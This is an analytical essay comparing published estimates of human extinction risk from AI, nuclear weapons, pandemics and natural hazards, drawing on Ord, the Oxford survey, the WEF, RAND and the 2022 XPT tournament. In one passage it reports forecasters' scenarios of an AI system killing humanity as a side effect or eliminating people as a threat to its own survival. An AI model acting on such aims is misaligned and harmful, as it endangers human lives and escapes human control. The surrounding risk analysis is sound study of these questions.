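| Supervolcano | – | 0.00003% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Asteroid or comet | – | 0.00013% | 0.0001% (1 in a million) |
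| All causes | 19% | – | 17% (1 in 6) |

AI is at or near the top of all three lists, though Pamlin and Armstrong's range for it starts at zero. Its lead over nuclear war varies from 5 to 1 in Oxford to 100 to 1 for Ord and up to 2,000 to 1 for Pamlin and Armstrong. The order of the lower risks also differs between lists. The Oxford participants thought an engineered pandemic twice as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and Ord puts the pandemic ahead by about 33 to 1, but Pamlin and Armstrong put nuclear war ahead by 50 to 1.

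In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord said that his book's chapters on each hazard contain scientific figures he can stand by, such as astronomers' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. He kept these separate from the subjective estimates in his table, which he does not expect the book's evidence to compel readers to accept. He published the subjective estimates because phrases such as "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten.

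Ord adds in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, a passage quoted in the online discussion *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*. That margin is narrow for such a speculative subject, but it can be used to test the ranking. If the figure for AI is three times too high and the one for nuclear war three times too low, the risk from AI is still about 11 times as high. If the figure for AI is three times too high and the one for engineered pandemics three times too low, pandemics come first, at 10% against 3.3%. Ord's estimates, with his own margin of error, therefore support ranking AI above nuclear war but not above engineered pandemics.

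Ord's total of 1 in 6 allows for people's efforts to reduce the dangers. He told 80,000 Hours that the total would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them. He expects warning signs and near misses to prompt action on AI and engineered pandemics in particular. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore rank it differently if only one of them expects governments to act.

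Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. If warming in this century made a collapse in the next unavoidable, he would count that collapse as part of this century's risk. The Oxford participants instead estimated deaths before 2100.

Ord describes one step of his estimate for AI. He starts from what he takes to be the overall expert view, that there is about a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans in almost every task will be developed this century. His final figure of 1 in 10 then implies about a one in five chance that such AI, once developed, leads to an existential catastrophe. He accepts that the evidence is far from watertight, and says it would not take much to move someone from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the risk from AI would be 10 times his figure for nuclear war instead of 100 times.

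James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020) argues that Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are much too high. According to Aird, Fodor puts the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, half Ord's figure for nuclear war. Fodor considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe, and warned readers not to take the number very seriously. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites another critic, David Thorstad, who thinks Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

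In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the estimates he had published in his book four years earlier. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range and climate scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme warming. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace. For pandemics and AI he saw large changes but no clear direction. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and governments had begun to pay attention to AI, but competition between AI companies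 had become more dangerous. These revisions put nuclear war above climate change, which the book had rated as equal risks, and leave AI far above both.

In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems capable of taking over the world and of doubling the speed of scientific progress. An even chance by 2038 implies a much better than even chance by 2120. If he still gave such systems a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, his figure for AI would now be well above 1 in 10. But he may also have changed the one in five estimate, and the two definitions of advanced AI differ slightly.

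### The World Economic Forum and RAND

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a much larger and more varied group than either of the other two lists. More than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society rated the likely impact of 33 risks over two and ten years, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Economic conflict between states came first over two years, and extreme weather came first over ten.

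These ratings put the risks in order, but they contain no probabilities and do not measure the absolute size of any risk. A risk rated 6 is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated 3. The order is also hard to interpret, because "likely impact" mixes how probable a risk is with how much damage it would do. Respondents may have ranked AI higher over the ten-year horizon because they expected its harm to be greater by then, more likely, or both.

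The Forum's respondents also considered harms much smaller than extinction. The Forum's definition of adverse outcomes from AI includes damage to individuals, businesses and economies, so someone worried only about unemployment could rate the AI risk highly. Nuclear war has no row of its own and could come under either armed conflict between states or a row that combines biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. So the survey can't show whether its respondents consider AI more dangerous than nuclear war.

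RAND, a US research organisation, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 to meet a requirement Congress had set in a 2022 law. Henry Willis and colleagues covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They reviewed what each could do, how its risk might change over the next decade and how good the evidence was, rather than asking people to rank them. The evidence was much better for asteroids than for AI, which RAND treated largely as something that could worsen other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

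Comparing the strength of the evidence for each risk does not rank the risks by danger. Weak evidence about AI means that its true risk could be far above or far below the usual estimates, so "poorly understood" does not mean "small". But RAND's approach does show differences in evidence that a single column of percentages hides, as in Ord's table, where 1 in a million for asteroids and 1 in 10 for AI look like the same kind of number.

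### How the choice of categories affects the answers

Anyone who draws up such a list has to decide what counts as one danger. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that different descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging:

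judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

People usually give a category a higher total probability when it is split into named parts, because the names remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one experiment, Stanford students judged on average that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the category made the answer more accurate here.

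The same effect can change how two hazards compare. Suppose AI and nuclear disaster each have a support of 4, so a person choosing between them gives each 50%. If the list then splits nuclear disaster into war, with a support of 3, and terrorism, with a support of 2, the nuclear total becomes 5 and AI's share falls to 44%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

People also tend to start from equal shares when they divide 100% among several possibilities, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. Each cause starts at 20% on a list of five and 11% on a list of nine. People then adjust towards what they believe, but usually too little. Someone who thinks AI accounts for 30% of the danger, but adjusts only halfway, would answer 25% on the list of five and about 21% on the list of nine. For a cause they believe accounts for only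 1%, they would answer about 11% and 6%. Starting from equal shares therefore makes the estimates for different hazards more similar and gives every listed hazard a minimum share.

The Oxford participants' medians ranged from 0.03% to 5%, so they did not divide the risk equally, which would have given each of the eight rows about 2.4% of the 19% total. Without nuclear wars, which the row for all wars already includes, the rows add up to about 17%. If unpacking had inflated them, they might have added up to more than the total. But the list may have raised the total as well, and no comparison group estimated the total without seeing the list.

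Regrouping the rows tests whether the way they were split helped AI. Nuclear dangers, pandemics and nanotechnology each had two rows, and AI had one. Adding each pair together gives 1.03% for nuclear dangers, 2.05% for pandemics and 5.5% for nanotechnology. AI drops from joint first to second, just behind nanotechnology but well ahead of the other two. If splitting a category inflates its total, it raised the figure for nuclear dangers but not for AI, so it cannot explain why AI ranked higher than nuclear dangers.

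The survey form had no rows for climate change or asteroids, and several participants wrote in climate disasters, resource shortages and totalitarian world government as additional risks. AI had an advantage over these omitted risks because every participant had to consider it, while they could overlook climate change. The survey therefore supports a comparison between AI and nuclear war much better than one between AI and climate change.

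Ord chose both the categories and the numbers, so he could allow for the way he had divided the dangers. But his "unaligned AI" category may not cover all the risk from AI. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with the help of a language model would presumably count as an engineered pandemic, and Ord said in 2024 that such models would increase the risk from bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities. Progress in AI can therefore raise the risk in both categories. "Unaligned AI" might also exclude a dictator who uses an obedient AI system to take power. A single estimate covering every catastrophe in which AI played an essential part would probably be higher than the 1 in 10 he gave for unaligned AI.

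The Forum's list seems to put AI at the greatest disadvantage, because it has separate rows for "misinformation and disinformation" and "cyber insecurity", although people increasingly use AI for both. Misinformation ranked second over two years, while AI ranked 30th. Respondents who worried about fake videos could record that under misinformation, which left less of their concern to record under AI.

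### Numbers without a method

The probabilities in the Oxford survey and Ord's table come from judgement, as is usual for AI. In their review *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2024, first published in 2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox examined 66 sources that give probabilities for catastrophes. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the figures rested at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

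Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating risk on criteria including rigour and how well they handle uncertainty. Adapted scientific models, which researchers have used for asteroids, climate change and pandemics, scored high on both. Opinion surveys scored medium for rigour and low for uncertainty, and individual opinions did worse on both. A ranking that puts AI above asteroids therefore compares an opinion with the output of a model, and part of the gap could come from the difference in method.

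A method does not guarantee a reliable number, though. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for supervolcanoes is about 1/300 of Ord's, even though geologists have a record of past eruptions.

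Beard and colleagues' main objection is that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist, and rarely explain how they reached their own. They recommend structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers. They suspect that many researchers avoid showing their reasoning or uncertainty because it would make them look less credible.

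Baum agreed with much of this, but argued that the easiest methods generally give the worst results, so better estimates will take more time and money. He also questioned how often anyone needs the probability, since some decisions don't depend on it, and he thought risk analysis should serve actual decisions and not become an academic exercise. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off but maintained that the field could easily improve both the quality of its methods and their ease of use.

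Beard and colleagues have the better case on the narrower matter of stating one's reasoning. Ord gave his starting point of one in two in a single sentence, and it lets readers see which part of his AI estimate a later forecast changes. Readers cannot check the Oxford median of 5% in this way. However, Baum's point about decisions matters for rankings. A government can judge whether to track asteroids on the merits of that project alone, but it needs some view of how AI and pandemics compare if it has to divide a fixed budget between them.

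Even a stated figure may not be stable. Aird quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the value of the future. Christiano called the numbers made up and added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Asking the same specialists again after a few months would be one of the easiest ways to test a ranking, but neither the Oxford survey nor Ord's table included such a test.

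### Who attends and who answers

According to Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the conference brought together scholars from many disciplines. Only one of its 21 talks was about AI and one about molecular nanotechnology, while several were about asteroids and other threats from space. Most of the people who ranked AI were therefore probably judging a field outside their own, and its joint first place can't be put down to AI researchers promoting their own subject.

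The conference participants were not a random sample of scholars either. People who think human extinction is a serious possibility are more likely to attend a four-day conference about it. In the model of individual answers, this raises the general level of the estimates without changing their order. But the conference may also have attracted people who take new technologies especially seriously, and put off nuclear weapons specialists who regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. That would move AI up the list, and we can't measure by how much from the published results.

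Averaging many opinions cancels out errors only if people form their opinions independently. Beard and colleagues point out that this is hard to ensure at conferences, where participants influence one another, and that anonymous online surveys may not solve the problem in such a close-knit field. Aird gives a similar warning about the whole database, since many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length.

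ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 19% from 2008. The agreement is less striking because Ord worked at the institute that ran the survey and gave a joint talk with Sandberg at the conference. The two totals also differ in how much of the risk comes from AI. Ord's 10% for AI is more than half of his total, while the Oxford median for AI is about a quarter of the 2008 total.

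Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field relies too heavily on one approach, and call for more varied methods and for public deliberation. They also report that by December 2021 one major funder, Open Philanthropy, had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, though not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. The funder may simply have followed the best available ranking, but grants also determine which researchers have jobs and attend conferences, so a high ranking for AI can help produce another high ranking later.

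Specialists in older fields may lean the other way. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked experts on infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. All but one gave useful answers, but only after he pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. They still refused to be quoted because they thought discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations. A list that takes its pandemic figure from such cautious specialists, and its AI figure from people who discuss extinction openly, could put AI further ahead than the two groups' private beliefs would justify.

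## The 2022 forecasting tournament: how AI ranked

The XPT largely avoided the problem of comparing one field's specialists with another's, because 88 superforecasters gave probabilities for both AI and nuclear weapons, using the same deadlines and definitions. They ranked nuclear weapons as the more likely cause of catastrophe by 2100, but AI as the more likely cause of extinction.

### Participants and procedure

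The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to its post on nuclear risk. Another of its posts, by Hadshar, reverses the two numbers, but that must be wrong, since 88 superforecasters answered the extinction questions. The experts were 32 AI specialists, about a dozen each in nuclear weapons and biological risks, nine in climate, and 15 people who study threats to humanity in general.

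The experts, like the people at the Oxford conference, were partly self-selected. The institute wrote to research organisations, university departments and companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts then chose among hundreds of applicants by their publications and work history. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

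*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first answered 59 forecasting questions individually. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument and revision. Finally, the merged teams read other teams' forecasts and arguments and revised once more. The published medians come from this last stage, by which time participants had typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

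The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, because it could not wait until 2100 to pay people. McCluskey worried that this encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words, though he thought the incentives were weak enough that many may have ignored them. If most participants expected others to rank the dangers in a certain order, the scoring would have rewarded them for predicting that order even if it was wrong.

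Participants had also seen earlier estimates. According to a comment on Hadshar's summary, the background documents on AI listed seven, including four of 5% and one of 10%. Another commenter, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% in the tournament, suspected that many people treated Ord's 10% as the highest estimate they could respectably give. The tournament is therefore not independent evidence for the order in the earlier lists.

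Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All the figures below are what people thought then.

### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median probabilities. "Domain experts" are specialists in the hazard named in that row, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
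|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The nuclear row covers weapons used by terrorists as well as by states, but not reactor accidents or dirty bombs. "Other natural causes" includes asteroids and volcanic eruptions, and the organisers ruled that it also includes an alien invasion. When McCluskey learned of the ruling, he raised his estimate for natural extinction from 0.01% to 2%. One such answer hardly affects the median of 88 answers, but it shows how much a person's estimate can depend on what the category includes.

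Climate change has no row, so these forecasts can't show how AI ranks against it. Nine climate specialists did take part, and the tournament covered climate in other questions.

The pathogen figures are the least reliable in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's funders worried that discussing the most lethal pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left the pathogen questions out of the tournament and asked them in a separate survey afterwards. Most participants answered, but in a single round without discussion. The experts' figures for engineered pathogens come from a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). It puts the experts' total risk of catastrophe at 28.95%, while the institute reports 20%, so its other figures need some caution too.

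The people who answered follow-up questions may also have differed from the full group. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered a post-tournament survey about AI had, during the tournament, given extinction from AI a median probability of 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If the same people answered the questions about pathogens, the ratio of AI risk to engineered pathogen risk is about 22 to 1, rather than the 38 to 1 the table implies.

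Individual answers varied enormously. Among all the participants who gave a figure above zero, the lowest 5% put extinction from AI at about 1 in a million or less, and extinction from nuclear weapons at about 1 in 140,000 or less. The highest 5% gave at least 37% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. AI therefore comes below nuclear weapons at the bottom of the range and far above them at the top. (Seven people gave exactly zero for AI and ten for nuclear weapons.)

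Geometric means reflect how individuals compared the two hazards better than medians do, because dividing one hazard's geometric mean by the other's gives the geometric mean of the individuals' own ratios. Excluding forecasts of zero, the geometric mean for extinction from AI was about six times that for nuclear weapons, close to the superforecasters' ratio of five. AI's lead therefore does not come only from using medians, though a sizeable minority may still have ranked nuclear weapons first.

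Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that all these figures could be too high or too low, because researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). He still considered it useful to record the figures and compare them with each other.

### Why severity reverses the order

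As with the Oxford survey, dividing each extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity will kill nearly everyone.

| Hazard | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | – |
| Other natural causes | 8.6% | – |

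The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Overall, they rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from a nuclear catastrophe.

The teams' written arguments help explain why forecasters expected so few nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many thought that even killing a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would be hard. It would take many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot in the atmosphere blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Some ruled out terrorism as a cause because they thought no terrorist group could acquire hundreds of weapons.

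Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived worldwide. A war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Nuclear winter could still reach people there, but forecasters disagreed about how severe it would be. Some expected a catastrophic winter after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause one.

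Several teams used the same argument about remote survivors against extinction from AI. One noted that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the survey's threshold for extinction. Another argued that an AI system at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down people in remote villages who posed no threat to it than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

Forecasters with higher estimates replied that AI could kill those people without hunting them. Hadshar quotes one team that imagined a system reducing atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding, and another that imagined a system cooling the planet to suit its computers. Others thought advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet conceived, or might deliberately eliminate humanity as a threat to its survival. Nuclear war seems to differ mainly because it ends, and survivors then only have to cope with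 its effects, whereas an AI system that had already defeated the world's armies could keep killing people.

These arguments help explain the order of the two hazards, but not why the superforecasters' figure for AI was 0.38% instead of, say, 0.05%. The institute's staff collected the arguments from team summaries. Some people contributed much more to these than others, and forecasters may have relied on reasons that the summaries left out.

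AI ranked lower for catastrophe because many forecasters in 2022 doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century, while more than 12,000 nuclear warheads already existed. Some teams thought progress would require new breakthroughs beyond larger models, and pointed to earlier failed predictions of advanced AI. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw the latest progress as the same kind of hype that had led to past disappointments.

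Answers to a follow-up question show how much these doubts about timing mattered. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people had given in the tournament. The AI specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%.

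The institute did not ask for a conditional estimate of catastrophe. But if the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate had risen by the same factor, it would have been about 9%, well above the 4% for nuclear weapons, and AI would have ranked first for both outcomes. The reversal may therefore depend as much on when forecasters in 2022 expected advanced AI as on how they thought it could kill people. Someone who has since become confident that AGI will arrive before 2070 can't just assume that the 2022 order for catastrophes still applies.

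### Do the experts and superforecasters agree on the ratios?

The AI specialists' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear specialists' median for extinction from nuclear weapons was about seven times the superforecasters'. Because these factors are close, the ratio of the AI median to the nuclear median is similar for the superforecasters (5.1 to 1) and the specialists (5.5 to 1). In the model of individual answers, two groups that differ only in their general level have the same ratio.

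However, the 5.5 to 1 ratio compares estimates from two different groups, 29 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists, so it doesn't describe any one group's ranking. The 44 experts from outside the nuclear field gave a median of 0.19% for nuclear extinction, which would make the AI specialists' 3% about 16 times as high. The 14 people who study threats to humanity in general gave 0.7%, which would make the ratio about 4 to 1. AI still ranks higher in each case, but the close match with the superforecasters' ratio looks partly accidental. With only 13 nuclear specialists, the median is a single person's answer, and recruiting a few different people could have changed it.

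The three groups of experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at between 7% and 8%, below the 12% that AI specialists gave for an AI catastrophe. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but the specialists ranked AI first for both catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about nuclear extinction than about nuclear catastrophe, and suggests that they may have differed more over the effects of nuclear winter than over the chance of war.

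Engineered pathogens do not fit the shared ratio. The specialists put the chance of extinction from them at 1% and the superforecasters at 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. The superforecasters therefore thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while by the specialists' figures pathogens were nearly twice as likely as nuclear weapons to do so.

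The disagreement over pathogens was much smaller for less severe outcomes. Forecasters in the main tournament estimated the chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) within five years. Clancy reports medians of 10.25% for experts and 4% for superforecasters, a difference of about 2.6 times. The difference was nearly four times for 10% of humanity and a hundred times for extinction. The two groups might therefore agree fairly well about how often bad pandemics will start but still rank the causes of extinction differently, because they disagree about how likely a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is to kill many more.

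Hadshar states that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks. This already looked doubtful for AI, and Ord's estimates for the other hazards allow a further check.

| Ratio of extinction or existential risks | Ord | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ÷ nuclear weapons | 100 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| AI ÷ engineered pathogens | 3 | 38 | 3 |
| Engineered pathogens ÷ nuclear weapons | 33 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
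| Nuclear weapons ÷ natural causes | 10 | 17 | – |

The statement holds only for the last row. Both Ord and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons roughly ten times above natural causes such as asteroids and eruptions. Both rank AI first but disagree about the size of its lead, and they rank engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons in opposite orders. The specialists' figures match Ord's when comparing AI with engineered pathogens, but not when comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

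Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes some futures that people survive. That could explain part of the gap over AI, but the effect would have to be very large. If the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear weapons stayed the same, their figure for existential catastrophe from AI would have to be 7.4% to match Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk. That is more than three times the 2.13% they gave for AI killing a tenth of humanity, so most of the additional catastrophes would have to leave more than 90% of people alive, at least at first. Some researchers take such futures seriously, but the published forecasts contain no evidence that the superforecasters thought them that likely.

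### Do the separate risks add up to the total?

If someone gives a small probability to every way humanity could go extinct, those probabilities should add up to roughly their probability of extinction from any cause. The superforecasters' medians for the five extinction hazards add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave when the institute asked about extinction from any cause. If the difference represented causes missing from the list, those causes would together account for 0.53% and rank first, above AI.

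But medians need not add up even when every individual's answers do. Suppose three people each worry mainly about a different hazard.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Second person | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Third person | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Each person's figures add up to their total, but the medians for the three hazards sum to 0.3%, a quarter of the median total. This is because the one high answer for each hazard doesn't affect that hazard's median, while each person's total includes their own high answer.

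This effect would disappear if participants' answers fell in the same order for every hazard, so that the same person gave the median answer in every column. XPT participants who gave high figures for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others, which should make the gap smaller than in the example. But the correlation was imperfect and the answers differed greatly, so the effect could still be large.

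The superforecasters may also have had in mind causes missing from the list, such as climate change or technologies that nobody has invented yet. The pathogen figures came from a later survey that not everyone answered. Some participants may also have chosen a round number such as 1% for extinction from any cause, without adding up the separate risks. A researcher can't tell from the medians alone which of these explanations apply, and would have to compare each participant's total with their separate answers to test coherence.

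For catastrophe, the superforecasters' five medians also add up to less than their estimate for the total, 7.98% compared with 9.05%. This is evidence against a strong unpacking effect, because if splitting the total into named hazards had greatly inflated their estimates, the sum would probably have exceeded the total, as it often does in experiments. The evidence is fairly weak, though, since the participants saw all the questions and could adjust their answers to fit.

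The specialists' figures for catastrophe err in the other direction. Even without natural pathogens, the figures for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 23%, more than the experts' total of 20%. Overlap between the hazards may explain some of the excess, but the main reason is probably that each hazard's figure comes from its own specialists, while the total comes from all the experts. Specialists may rate their own hazard higher than other experts do. For nuclear extinction, the specialists' median was nearly three times that of the experts from outside the field. A ranking based on specialists' answers about their own subjects can therefore change depending on who is recruited from each field, even if nobody's opinion changes.

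### Where participants would spend the money

The institute also asked participants to divide resources among the dangers, once at the start of the tournament and once at the end. Hadshar describes three questions:

- how to divide an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risk
- how to divide the time of 100 additional researchers who could work in many fields
- how to divide $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk in a world where nobody yet spends anything on it.

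The two groups answered the three questions in two surveys, producing twelve allocations. AI received the largest share in eleven of them. The exception was the $50 billion question in the survey after the tournament, where superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. In both groups and both surveys, AI's share was smaller on this question than on the other two.

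Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded. The first two questions concern additional resources, which do the most good where little work has been done. The third starts from zero spending, so existing spending on nuclear security shouldn't affect the answer. A superforecaster could therefore think nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, want more total spending on them than on AI, and still give the next $10,000 to AI.

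The wording is another possible explanation. The $10,000 question was about "X-risk", short for existential risk, while the $50 billion question was about "catastrophic risk". The superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction and nuclear weapons first for catastrophe, so they may have followed their own probabilities for the outcome in each question. The questions also differed in whether the money was additional, so it is impossible to tell from the answers which difference mattered more. Asking about additional money for catastrophic risk, and about a budget starting from zero for existential risk, would separate the two effects.

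Even then, the shares would reflect how much good people thought the money would do, as well as how likely they thought each catastrophe was. Someone who thought AI very dangerous but impossible to make safer would give it nothing, while someone who thought it a smaller danger that a few researchers could greatly reduce might give it most of the budget. The superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of the additional resources, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

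## Whose ranking to trust: failed persuasion and the 2025 accuracy check

At the end of the XPT, superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of about eight. The two groups also disagreed on whether AI or nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe. To look for reasons to trust one group over the other, the Forecasting Research Institute had them try to persuade each other and checked their forecasts on questions that have since resolved.

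### Four months of paid argument

The institute gave XPT participants a financial reason to argue well by paying cash prizes to those whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the debate was uneven. Sometimes an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the discussion stopped there. At other times, a participant changed a forecast after a teammate pointed out an overlooked fact.

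The medians for extinction from AI by 2100 moved as follows.

| | Start of tournament | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Specialists ÷ superforecasters | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' figure was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on even this change. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and they were not, because the participants had read one another's comments for months. News of growing attention to AI safety, rather than the superforecasters, may also have reassured the specialists.

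The specialists' change of mind matters more for the ranking than for the dispute about levels. If the nuclear specialists' estimate had been at its final 0.55% throughout, the specialists' ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk would have fallen from 11 to 5.5 during the tournament, and only then come close to the superforecasters' ratio of 5.1.

### Why so few people changed their minds

In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues argue that the result makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views than if they were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities exactly as far as new evidence warrants. They suggest that participants did this more freely on distant questions because they wouldn't face embarrassment in their lifetimes if they were wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme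 long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

But an unbiased person could also show that pattern, by expecting ordinary progress for two years and disaster in fifty. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. The superforecasters also lacked feedback, and some of them had firm views too. Three declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

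Participants complained about the format, which was mostly written comments on a website. Some found that others replied rarely or without an open mind. Karger, who read the debates as an administrator, thought some conversations were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He would now ask fewer questions and guide the disagreements more closely.

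Many participants also left early. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison by the AI model Claude of the 2023 and 2025 versions of the XPT paper, quotes the number who completed all four stages as 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. By that count, about a fifth of the superforecasters and just over half of the experts dropped out. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thinks those who left would not have changed theirs much either.

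The same comparison lists criticisms from reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research. They asked whether seeing earlier estimates had anchored participants, whether the choice of experts was reasonable, and whether dropouts had biased the results. They also criticised the lack of training, the method of combining forecasts and the confidence intervals.

The first two points are the most relevant to the ranking. If the earlier estimates were higher for AI than for nuclear weapons, as Ord's were, anchoring on them would have widened AI's lead as well as raising estimates overall. The criticism of the intervals is also fair. The paper's intervals show how much a median might change with a different sample of similar forecasters, so the whole group could be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

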